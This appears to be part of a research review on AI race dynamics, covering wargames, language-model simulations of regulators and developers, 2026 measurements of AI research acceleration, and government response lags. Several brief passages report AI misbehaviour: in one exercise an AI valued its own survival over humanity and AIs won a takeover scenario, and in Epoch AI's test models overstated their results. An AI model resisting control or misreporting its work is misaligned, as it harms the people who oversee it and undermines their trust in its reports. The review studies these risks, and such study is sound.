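Research moves through four levels of technology. The top level is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Some projects also increase a team's capacity for further research, which is the closest the rules come to recursive self-improvement. The facilitator settles contested actions by weighing the teams' soft, military and cyber power, often with a dice roll. A final roll usually decides whether the most advanced AI is safe.

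### How often players raced and cooperated

Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly describe frequencies in words, without counts.

| Event | How often it happened |
|---|---|
| **Companies race when all research is public** | Almost always |
| **States race through their companies** | Most games |
| **States race each other directly** | A large minority of games |
| **The runner-up attacks to stop the leader** | Quite a few games |
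| **Players agree to slow down or develop AI jointly** | Few games |
| **At least one party breaks such an agreement** | Usually |
| **A team delays deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns** | Never |

Facilitators offered teams the option to delay in almost every game, and many players already knew about the dangers of AI, so knowing the danger was not enough to make teams hold back. But the players risked nothing real and knew the session was nearly over, so real leaders might hesitate more. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) quotes the designers as observing that companies stressed safety to governments while "often deprioritizing it internally".

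The threat of attack often failed to stop the leader from pursuing the most advanced AI, which bears on the argument for deterrence by sabotage. Military conflict never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave the survivors a reason to deploy AI quickly.

When players reach an agreement, the facilitator can secretly ask each party whether it will comply. Cheating is harder if the players have put more effort into verification. Agreements drafted in a hurry near the end often collapsed into cyber or military conflict. The best outcomes followed early recognition of the danger, years of building trust, and strict verification.

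### Moves that the equations leave out

Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common actions. The follower in Gan's model of a pause catches up gradually, but a successful theft in *Intelligence Rising* can close the gap in a single turn, often just before the game ends. To include theft, a model would need to let the follower's lag suddenly fall to zero.

US elections also disrupted agreements, because a new president might abandon the previous one's commitments. None of the models in the earlier sections includes this effect. Suppose, for illustration, that each presidential election has a 25 percent chance of ending an agreement. An agreement would then have only a 56 percent chance of surviving two elections, even if neither side cheats.

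Companies did not always act with their governments. Chinese companies usually worked so closely with the state that the two acted as one player. US companies more often made secret plans that broke their promises to the government. A model that treats each country as one player therefore misses one way an agreement between governments can fail.

### What the facilitators built in

In most games, companies outpaced governments, whose policies were usually late and narrow. Some players on government teams were still working on misinformation while companies were pursuing the most advanced AI. But the designers wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The games therefore show that players seldom prevented this outcome, but not how likely it is in the real world.

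The designers chose a pace of AI progress faster than their own median estimates so that players would consider that possibility. They later found that pace surprisingly accurate. Facilitators made it harder to nationalise a company in the United States than in China. They also differed from one another in how they judged the safety of an advanced AI system. Most players were from Europe or North America, so the finding that China acted more consistently than the United States reflects how these players imagined China.

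Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. The three facilitators had helped design the game, regularly compared experiences, and co-wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. To reduce bias, a colleague who had not run any of the games led the review, and each facilitator listed conclusions independently before the group discussed them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want teams in other parts of the world to design and run their own exercises.

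### Exercises on a fast takeoff

About 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which self-improvement leads to superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes an exercise based on the scenario. A dozen people played roles such as the US president, the president's chief of staff and the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and AI abilities rose at the scenario's pace.

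Adler played the AI, and a dice roll determined that it valued its own survival over what was right for humanity. The exercise could therefore show what people might do if AI had such values, but not how likely AI is to have them. Adler also points out that a real superintelligence would plan better than he could.

The outcome of an exercise can depend on the attitudes assigned to governments. In one exercise using the AI Futures Project's format, a competent US government that feared losing control of AI led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China had that fear but the United States, which was ahead, did not. China had little to offer the United States in return for a pause, and little time, because the exercise began only about nine months before superintelligence. The AIs won easily. One game of each kind is too few to estimate probabilities, but the contrast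 is consistent with Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a worried state cannot stop a rival that sees little danger.

Language models could take over some of the facilitator's work. In *Scaling wargaming for global catastrophic risks with AI*, Rai describes a design in which people still choose the actions, while one model forecasts the results and another turns them into a story. Rai finds that adding players helps because people try different things early on. Using the same model in every game would make the judging more consistent but also repeat that model's biases.

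### Language models as regulators, developers and users

Language models can also replace the human players. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large play a user, a developer and a regulator. The user chooses whether to adopt an AI product, the developer whether to make it safe, and the regulator whether to enforce the rules. Adoption raises the regulator's payoff by 4, and enforcement lowers its payoff by either 0.5 or 5. The table compares the main results from one-round games.

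| Version of the game | Game theory | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Users cannot see what regulators do, low cost** | Users usually adopt unsafe AI | Users often refuse | Similar to GPT-4o |
| **Users cannot see what regulators do, high cost** | Users usually adopt unsafe AI | Users mostly refuse | Users adopt safe, regulated AI |
| **Users can respond to regulators, low cost** | Users adopt safe, regulated AI | Users mostly adopt safe, regulated AI | Users refuse |
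| **Users can respond to regulators, high cost** | Users refuse | More trust and compliance than predicted | Users refuse |

Each language model clearly matched the theory in only one of the four versions. Letting users respond to the regulator's reputation increased trust with GPT-4o and eliminated it with Mistral Large, so a researcher who tested only one model would have drawn the wrong general conclusion. When enforcement costs were high, users played by GPT-4o tended to refuse the product even when an unsafe one would still have given them a benefit of 0.8, which a player who cared only about the stated payoffs would not do.

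Playing ten rounds did not reliably produce cooperation either. With GPT-4o, developers and regulators cooperated at first and then did so less. With Mistral Large, cooperation fell at first and then recovered. Giving the players personalities, such as making the regulator strict or the developer aggressive, made the two models' results more alike.

Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models combined the payoffs with attitudes from their training data, such as the public's partial trust in AI. They argue that the game was too unusual for the models to have learned its solution in training. That is a good reason to think the models didn't memorise the solution, but a model could still repeat published opinions about regulation or stories about an AI race.

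Balabanova and colleagues used the same two language models in their one-round game with commentators. When commentators investigated developers, regulators made no effort, as game theory predicts. When commentators investigated regulators, regulators still mostly made no effort, contrary to the prediction, and developers were less safe than predicted.

Balabanova and colleagues labelled every player's options A and B so that loaded words such as "trust" would not affect the choice. But the prompt still described the roles in words, including a developer who might fall behind competitors. It also listed 16 outcomes with 64 payoffs, and the model had to output only its choice, so a surprising choice could reflect poor arithmetic instead of a view about regulation.

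### Checking whether the players understand the game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested for this problem with 41 questions about a game's rules, payoffs and state. Language models could remember the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate expected payoffs. Giving them correct arithmetic or changing the answer format could change their later choices, even though the game was the same.

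Their game is a race without a government, closely related to Han and colleagues' race between safe and unsafe developers. In each round, a company that chooses safe development advances 1 step, and one that chooses unsafe development advances 1.5 steps and earns more. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the company in front at the end wins a prize of 100, which tied companies share. A winner may then lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of its choices that were unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

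The rules give these expected payoffs for two companies that never change their choice. The last column shows the most common strategy in the corresponding evolutionary game.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Predicted strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | Always unsafe |
| **60%** | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | Start unsafe, then copy the rival |
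| **90%** | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | Start safe, then copy the rival |

At 10 percent, unsafe development is the dominant strategy. At 60 percent, the choice between always safe and always unsafe is a Stag Hunt, and a company should choose safety only if it thinks its rival is more than 68 percent likely to do the same. At 90 percent, a 3 percent chance that the rival will choose safety is enough.

Among the seven language models that Pham and colleagues tested, even those with similar overall rates of unsafe choices could respond differently to risk, to the rival's last move, and to being ahead or behind. In games with three to five players, adding competitors did not steadily increase or reduce unsafe choices.

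People do not simply follow the theory either. When people played the two-player game in an earlier experiment, raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no clear difference. Their later choices depended more on the rival's previous move, who was ahead, and their own first choice. A language model that departs from the theory may therefore still be realistic, but it may depart for different reasons than people do. For this reason, Pham and colleagues compare whole sequences of choices, and they limit their conclusions to the models and prompts they tested.

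### Companies and states played by language models

A 2026 prototype simulates four AI companies under the US and Chinese governments. Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek's model each play the role of their own developer. In each one-year turn, a company takes up to two of seven actions, such as buying computing power, lobbying its government or weakening a competitor. Panels of three language models check the proposed actions, score the companies and adjust the governments' attitudes.

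The designers ran dozens of three-year games. More communication between companies increased cooperation, and a simulated breakthrough in AI safety encouraged openness. A partial state takeover of computing resources encouraged companies to gather resources. But the scoring formula also strongly influenced behaviour. More weight on resources led companies to buy more computing power, while more weight on the judges' ratings rewarded restraint.

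The prototype has no matching mathematical game to test it against, and its designers say that three turns are too few to identify a lasting equilibrium. The players always tell the truth about their actions, which rules out the secret cheating that undermined agreements in *Intelligence Rising*. They also cannot sign a treaty or make a binding safety commitment. The designers propose adding deception and enforceable agreements, without which the prototype cannot test whether governments could hold back a race.

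Language models may also be poor stand-ins for national leaders. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a simulation of nuclear crises, cites a 2024 comparison in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China crisis and reacted strongly to how researchers framed the scenario. The paper also cites an experiment with nearly 32,000 decisions, in which Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents while OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when this hurt them badly. Researchers can measure such tendencies precisely by repeating an experiment many times, but repetition doesn't make them representative of a government.

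*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses language models to study how changes in a game affect behaviour, and to examine the models' private written reasoning. It does not treat the models as copies of human decision-makers or states. Buscemi and colleagues have a more direct use in mind, because governments and companies may ask AI systems to help draft rules. For that purpose, researchers need to know a model's own tendencies, but they would have to test the systems that officials use.

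## What has been observed of AI research speed and government action

Most inputs to the models above are judgements, but in 2026 several organisations measured how fast AI research was moving. Companies and governments also began to respond that year, so there is now a short record of how long a response takes.

### Anthropic: about twice as fast

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For 11 weeks, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

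The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR suggested that the estimate of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

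METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) found that the scores also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. If that is right, less of the acceleration comes from AI speeding up research.

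In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

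The estimate surprised some specialists. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026).

Controlled experiments do little to settle how much AI speeds up research. METR (2026) tried to time software developers working with and without AI, but a growing number refused to take part because they did not want to work without it. Their absence probably makes the measured speed-up too low. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

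Counts of code are easy to collect but hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, each researcher's output must have more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree.

### OpenAI: a sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI published a different kind of measurement: pretraining loss, also expressed as perplexity. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and is taken before the later training that teaches the model to reason and solve problems. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), used data on 13 models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should adopt pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress.

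Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss. It fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give factors of about 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

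The loss had barely moved for years, so even a moderate fall looks large by comparison and does not mean that AI progress became seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through later training. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

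OpenAI may also have been catching up. According to *gw's Shortform* (2026), the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index has a matching break in 2026. In a note published on 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that this is because models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. Kaplan (2026) had published Anthropic's loss curve the day before in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. That curve also seems to fall faster in 2026,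 though less clearly than OpenAI's.

AI progress can accelerate because of a new training method, even if AI is not speeding up AI research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration at about the time reasoning models appeared, when developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. One of its four measures, a test that gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. Recent training had not focused on those conditions.

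### Google DeepMind and the invention of new methods

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The company said its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. It attributed the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment.

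AI nevertheless produced 91.3 percent of the company's code changes by September, but only 11.9 percent went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction, according to the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). These shares are weak evidence of research speed. If AI did 11.9 percent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would be 14 percent faster. If it also halved the time that the rest took, research would be 2.3 times as fast.

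On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, meaning that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI can do a large share of this work without progress getting any faster.

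In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested the hardest part of AI research by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. It gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but the method was not new to them.

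| Evidence | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **METR on Anthropic** | Growth of benchmark scores | About 2 times as fast (1.1 to 2.9) |
| **METR on OpenAI** | Fall in pretraining loss | About 7 times as fast (4 to 10) |
| **Google DeepMind on itself** | Growth of its own capability index | No significant speed-up |
| **Epoch AI's test** | Ability to invent a training method | 2 and 15 percent of the human gain |

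Part of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the companies, and the rest comes from what each organisation measured. An AI that writes code and runs experiments can double a company's pace even if people still come up with most of the important ideas. But in Tadepalli's model, the tasks that still need people would eventually limit the speed-up.

### What this implies for feedback strength

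None of these results is a feedback strength, which also depends on how much capability rose while research sped up. METR's estimate allows a rough calculation that is not in its report. According to dprkay, the recent trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, so the earlier trend was about 15. From the middle of the earlier period to the middle of the later one is about 15.5 months, in which Anthropic's models gained roughly 27 points. If 4.5 points correspond to one doubling, as in Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, capability rose about 60-fold. The growth rate rose 1.9-fold, so

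e = ln 1.9 / ln 60 ≈ 0.16.

But this treats staff and chips as constant, when both were growing. Cunningham and colleagues put the growth of research effort at threefold a year. If staff and chips grew at that rate and research sped up in proportion, progress should have become about four times as fast in 15.5 months even without feedback. It became only 1.9 times as fast, so e would be negative under these assumptions.

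| Speed-up at Anthropic | e if staff and chips stayed constant | e if they grew threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| **1.1 times** | 0.03 | −0.42 |
| **1.9 times** | 0.16 | −0.19 |
| **2.9 times** | 0.20 | −0.07 |

Changing the number of points per doubling would change the size of e but not its sign. METR's 80 percent figure does not determine the sign either, because it describes acceleration above an earlier trend, and just sustaining that trend may have required growing staff and compute.

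The current speed of progress matters as much as the feedback. At 29 points a year, capability rises tenfold in about six months. The simulation in the section on growth models started at a speed at which the same rise would take 28 months. If danger began at ten times today's capability, a government would have about 10 months at e = −0.4 and 5 months at e = 0.2, so a one-year response lag would be too long in either case. If danger began at 100 times today's capability, it would have between 8 months and 3 years. This measure of capability includes gains from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, and nobody knows at what level danger begins.

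### From warning to measure

The best documented starting date for measuring a government's response lag is 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on that date was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

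On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Six companies signed the White House accord 17 days later. On 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month after that.

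| Date | Step | Days after 15 July | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **12 September 2026** | Amodei calls for a slowdown | 59 | Appeal |
| **29 September 2026** | Companies sign the White House accord | 76 | Voluntary |
| **5 November 2026** | METR publishes its findings on Anthropic | 113 | Information only |
| **30 November 2026** | Amodei asks Congress for a mandatory freeze | 138 | Proposal for a binding law |
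| **31 December 2026** | Safety teams and outside auditors due | 169 | Voluntary |
| **31 January 2027** | Minimum standards due | 200 | Voluntary |

Employees of AI companies had also issued a public statement in July, 60 to 90 days before the accord. Heads of state issued an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, but neither document has legal force.

The public learned of METR's judgement about the July models more than halfway through the 200 days. At 29 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic's models would gain about 16 points over the 200 days, roughly the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

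These dates do not prove that one step caused the next, since the White House may have been preparing the accord before Amodei's essay. Counting from 12 September instead of 15 July shortens the lag to 110 days for the auditors and 141 days for the standards. The deadlines concern safety controls, so they are weak evidence of how long a government would need to impose a limit on speed. Amodei was still asking Congress for such a limit after 138 days.

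### What the companies and states agreed

The two largest steps towards coordination between companies were offers to accept outside inspection and proposals for common limits. In September, Anthropic offered outside evaluators nearly the same access as its own staff have, and OpenAI said it would support similar reviews, according to cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026).

Pachocki then proposed that developers commit to common limits based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI. The idea resembles the moving safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, linked the proposal to the companies' promise to develop safety standards under the White House accord.

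Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the exchange of data but did not think a limit on loss would be enough. Developers held back on pretraining could get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit rose. Mowshowitz adds that differences in data and in how models divide text make losses hard to compare between companies.

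METR's work at Anthropic is the closest thing to verification in this record. It gave outsiders enough access to contradict the company's public wording, but Anthropic could still decide which evidence the public saw. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. An earlier review, in May, gives another reason not to rely on a developer's own account: METR (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still accepted the conclusion because other evidence supported it.

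Some critics quoted by cnBeta see the companies' calls for a slowdown as regulatory capture, an attempt to use rules against smaller rivals. Huxiu's article argues that an intelligence explosion is still far away, because training runs take months, new data centres take years, and AI cannot reliably check its own work on open-ended problems. If so, the companies are asking for limits on progress that physical constraints already slow. METR found no obvious bottleneck within a year, which weakens this objection but does not rule out later bottlenecks.

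After a summit with China in September, the US government announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

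The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement. An incident channel could help each side interpret an accident, but inspectors have nothing to check when an agreement is unwritten. None of these commitments limits how fast either country develops AI.

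### How much speed the proposals would remove

The accord does not limit the speed of AI research, so its enforcement strength, as the models define it, is 0. The two main proposals would do more, and their effects can be estimated.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* examines what would happen if developers capped loss but kept improving their models in other ways. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). A cap that every developer obeyed would therefore have an enforcement strength of at most about 0.48 (range 0.25 to 0.65). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models, especially if a cap led them to put all their effort into other kinds of training.

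In the simulation, with a one-year lag and three years of safety work, a government needed a strength of at least 0.35 at e = 0 and 0.58 at e = 0.2. A cap on loss would be enough at e = 0 but would probably fail at e = 0.2.

Amodei's proposal would bar companies for 60 to 90 days from using a newly trained breakthrough model to research its successors. At an improvement rate of 29 points a year, companies would have to do that research with models about 5 to 7 points weaker. If each point adds 9 percent to research effort, as estimated from Anthropic engineers' reports, the freeze would lower research effort by 34 to 46 percent. Research speed would probably fall by less, because the engineers very likely overestimated their gains and because research also depends on compute. The freeze would delay the feedback but not stop it, because each model would eventually become available for research.

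### The ranges that the record allows

| Input | What the 2026 record supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedback strength** | About −0.4 to 0.2 while people still lead the research | Whether it is above zero now, and how far it rises when AI leads |
| **Response lag** | 2.5 months to a voluntary accord and 5.5 to 6.5 months to its deadlines | The lag for a binding limit on speed, beyond a minimum of 4.5 months |
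| **Enforcement strength** | 0 for the accord; an estimated 0.25 to 0.65 for a cap on loss that everyone obeys | Whether developers would comply, and whether rivals abroad would too |

The range for feedback strength rules out the strongest cases in the simulation, but only for research as it worked in 2026. Chan and colleagues' figure of 0.39 describes fully automated research, which no company has yet achieved. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If that happens, a government that based its policy on the 2026 measurements would be using an outdated value of e.

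The lags also come from a favourable case, because six companies signed the accord voluntarily and it slowed them only a little. A law that forced them to slow down by a third or a half would meet more resistance.

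## Assumptions that decide whether a model ends in catastrophe

The 2026 record narrows the range of some numerical inputs to a model, but modellers must also make assumptions about what kind of process AI development is. Six of these assumptions most affect whether a model ends in catastrophe, and specialists disagree about each one.

### Whether growth keeps accelerating

With strong positive feedback, even a capable government soon runs out of time to respond. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) gives five reasons to doubt that self-improvement would keep accelerating: the claim is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence; good ideas become harder to find; one slow step can hold up the whole process; hardware runs into physical limits; and intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power used to produce it.

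Thorstad uses drug research and computer chips to show how much harder it can become to find new ideas. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs, but in the 2000s, a billion dollars led to less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because research effort rose 18-fold.

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Thorstad criticises, defined the speed of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", meaning resistance to further improvement. If design effort rises in proportion to intelligence, the strength of the feedback depends on how recalcitrance changes. The last column shows how long a tenfold rise in intelligence takes when improvement starts at the same speed as in the worked simulation.

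| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Feedback strength e | Years to a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Falls in inverse proportion** | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Stays constant** | 0 | 2.3 |
| **Rises in proportion** | −1 | 9 |

Bostrom supports the top row with the history of computer chips, assuming that they improved with roughly constant effort. Thorstad responds that the effort increased 18-fold. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) explores the bottom row, which would apply if a system used up its easiest improvements early. Benthall also argues that an AI cannot get much better at prediction just by rewriting itself, because its calculations cannot become more than perfectly accurate, its speed depends on its chips, and better data has to come from outside. This argument applies to a sealed system, but AI companies keep giving their systems new chips and data.

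Neither critic shows that growth would slow before AI became dangerous. Thorstad disputes the claim that growth will continue until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but accepts that falling research productivity may not stop smaller advances. A 1960 model projected that world population would reach infinity by 2026. Growth slowed instead, but only after the population had risen from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. If a tenfold rise in AI capability is dangerous, showing that a millionfold rise is unlikely does little to help a government.

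Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, accepts that a superintelligent system may appear and asks how quickly it could put its intelligence to use. In Luuk's model, an agent tests one idea at a time. With probability β it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a share r of ideas work. Each test therefore succeeds with probability β + (1 − β)r. If r is 0.1, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91 percent of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19 percent of the time, so the first is 4.8 times as fast. Even if working ideas are much rarer, the first agent can be at most nine times as fast (0.9/0.1).

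Intelligence also doesn't shorten the tests. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always picked the best idea needed 902 units of time when tests were slow physical experiments, and 9.4 when they were digital.

The cap on speed follows partly from the definitions, because β cannot exceed 1 and no agent in the simulation improves its own β. Luuk also accepts that purely digital work is an exception, and most AI research is digital. The argument is therefore stronger against rapid invention of new weapons or factories by an AI than against rapid self-improvement.

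### Whether safety research keeps up

In the worked simulation, safety research took a fixed amount of time, but AI could speed it up too. The next table shows how many years' worth of safety work, at the original pace, researchers finish before capability has risen tenfold. In the middle column, safety research speeds up by the square root of the speed-up in capability growth, so when capability grows nine times faster, safety research goes three times faster.

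| Feedback strength e | No speed-up of safety research | Square-root speed-up | Same speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| **0.5** | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| **1** | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

If safety research speeds up as much as capability growth, feedback strength no longer matters. A government would still need to gain time for the last 0.7 years of a three-year safety programme, but researchers would finish that work quickly. At e = 0.5, a halt of less than 12 weeks just before the danger level would be enough, compared with nearly 20 months if safety research did not speed up. This supports the AI Futures Project's preference for gaining time late, provided that the government can halt capability research at the right moment and people can trust the AI's safety work.

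*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence that AI can speed up alignment research. In the study, AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception, flattery and the invention of facts. The best methods reduced all ten and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Experienced researchers submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and for all seven the agents found a method better than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

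The agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest between the two. The agents also needed several good tests to work towards, because with only one, their improvements did not carry over to other situations.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of safety research lacks good tests. Capability researchers can train a model, measure its performance and try again. Safety researchers cannot release a possibly dangerous model to see whether it does harm, so they rely on substitute tests and must judge what the results mean. Training an AI on human approval would leave mainly the errors people fail to notice.

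Copies of one AI may also share blind spots. Suppose three safety checks each miss a dangerous model 10 percent of the time. All three miss it once in a thousand cases if their errors are independent, but once in ten if the errors come from one shared flaw. Bowkis and colleagues warn that mistaking shared errors for independent ones could make an overall safety assessment badly wrong even if every study in it were correct.

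Conitzer considers full automation of alignment research a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that does it would be the last alignment work people did. He calls relying on it a "Hail Mary" approach, though better than nothing if recursive self-improvement goes ahead anyway.

AI systems' weak research judgement could hold back both capabilities and safety research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI research proposals with published human papers. Among those that did not match the direction the field later took, experts judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than the human papers. Weak judgement would slow an intelligence explosion, but it would not help safety research catch up.

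### One disaster or a series of warnings

Most of the models end in a single irreversible disaster, so governments never get to learn from a smaller accident. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard rate of catastrophe is 10 percent a year and that a government cuts it to 1 percent only after a smaller accident. If smaller accidents never happen, the chance of surviving ten years is 37 percent. If they happen every two years on average and the government acts at once, the chance is 77 percent. If the government takes two years to respond, it is 64 percent.

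Bowkis and colleagues defend the more pessimistic assumption. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible ether, and the mistake did no great harm before experiments and Einstein's theory corrected it. But an over-optimistic assessment of an AI could lead a company to deploy it before anyone found the error.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to expect warnings. Many of the worst risks from advanced AI may harm its own developers and users first, whereas a nuclear power is less exposed to accidents with its own weapons. The review also criticizes most models for assuming a winner-takes-all race, since several AI systems could coexist and serve different markets. Losing the lead would then be less damaging, and developers would have less reason to ignore a warning.

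Catastrophe might also happen gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI scheming or seizing power, because companies, states and individuals each gain by relying on AI a little more. Modeling catastrophe this way removes the sudden threshold but doesn't make the outcome safer. A government waiting for an accident might never see one, and by the time it noticed the problem, it might depend on the systems it needed to restrain.

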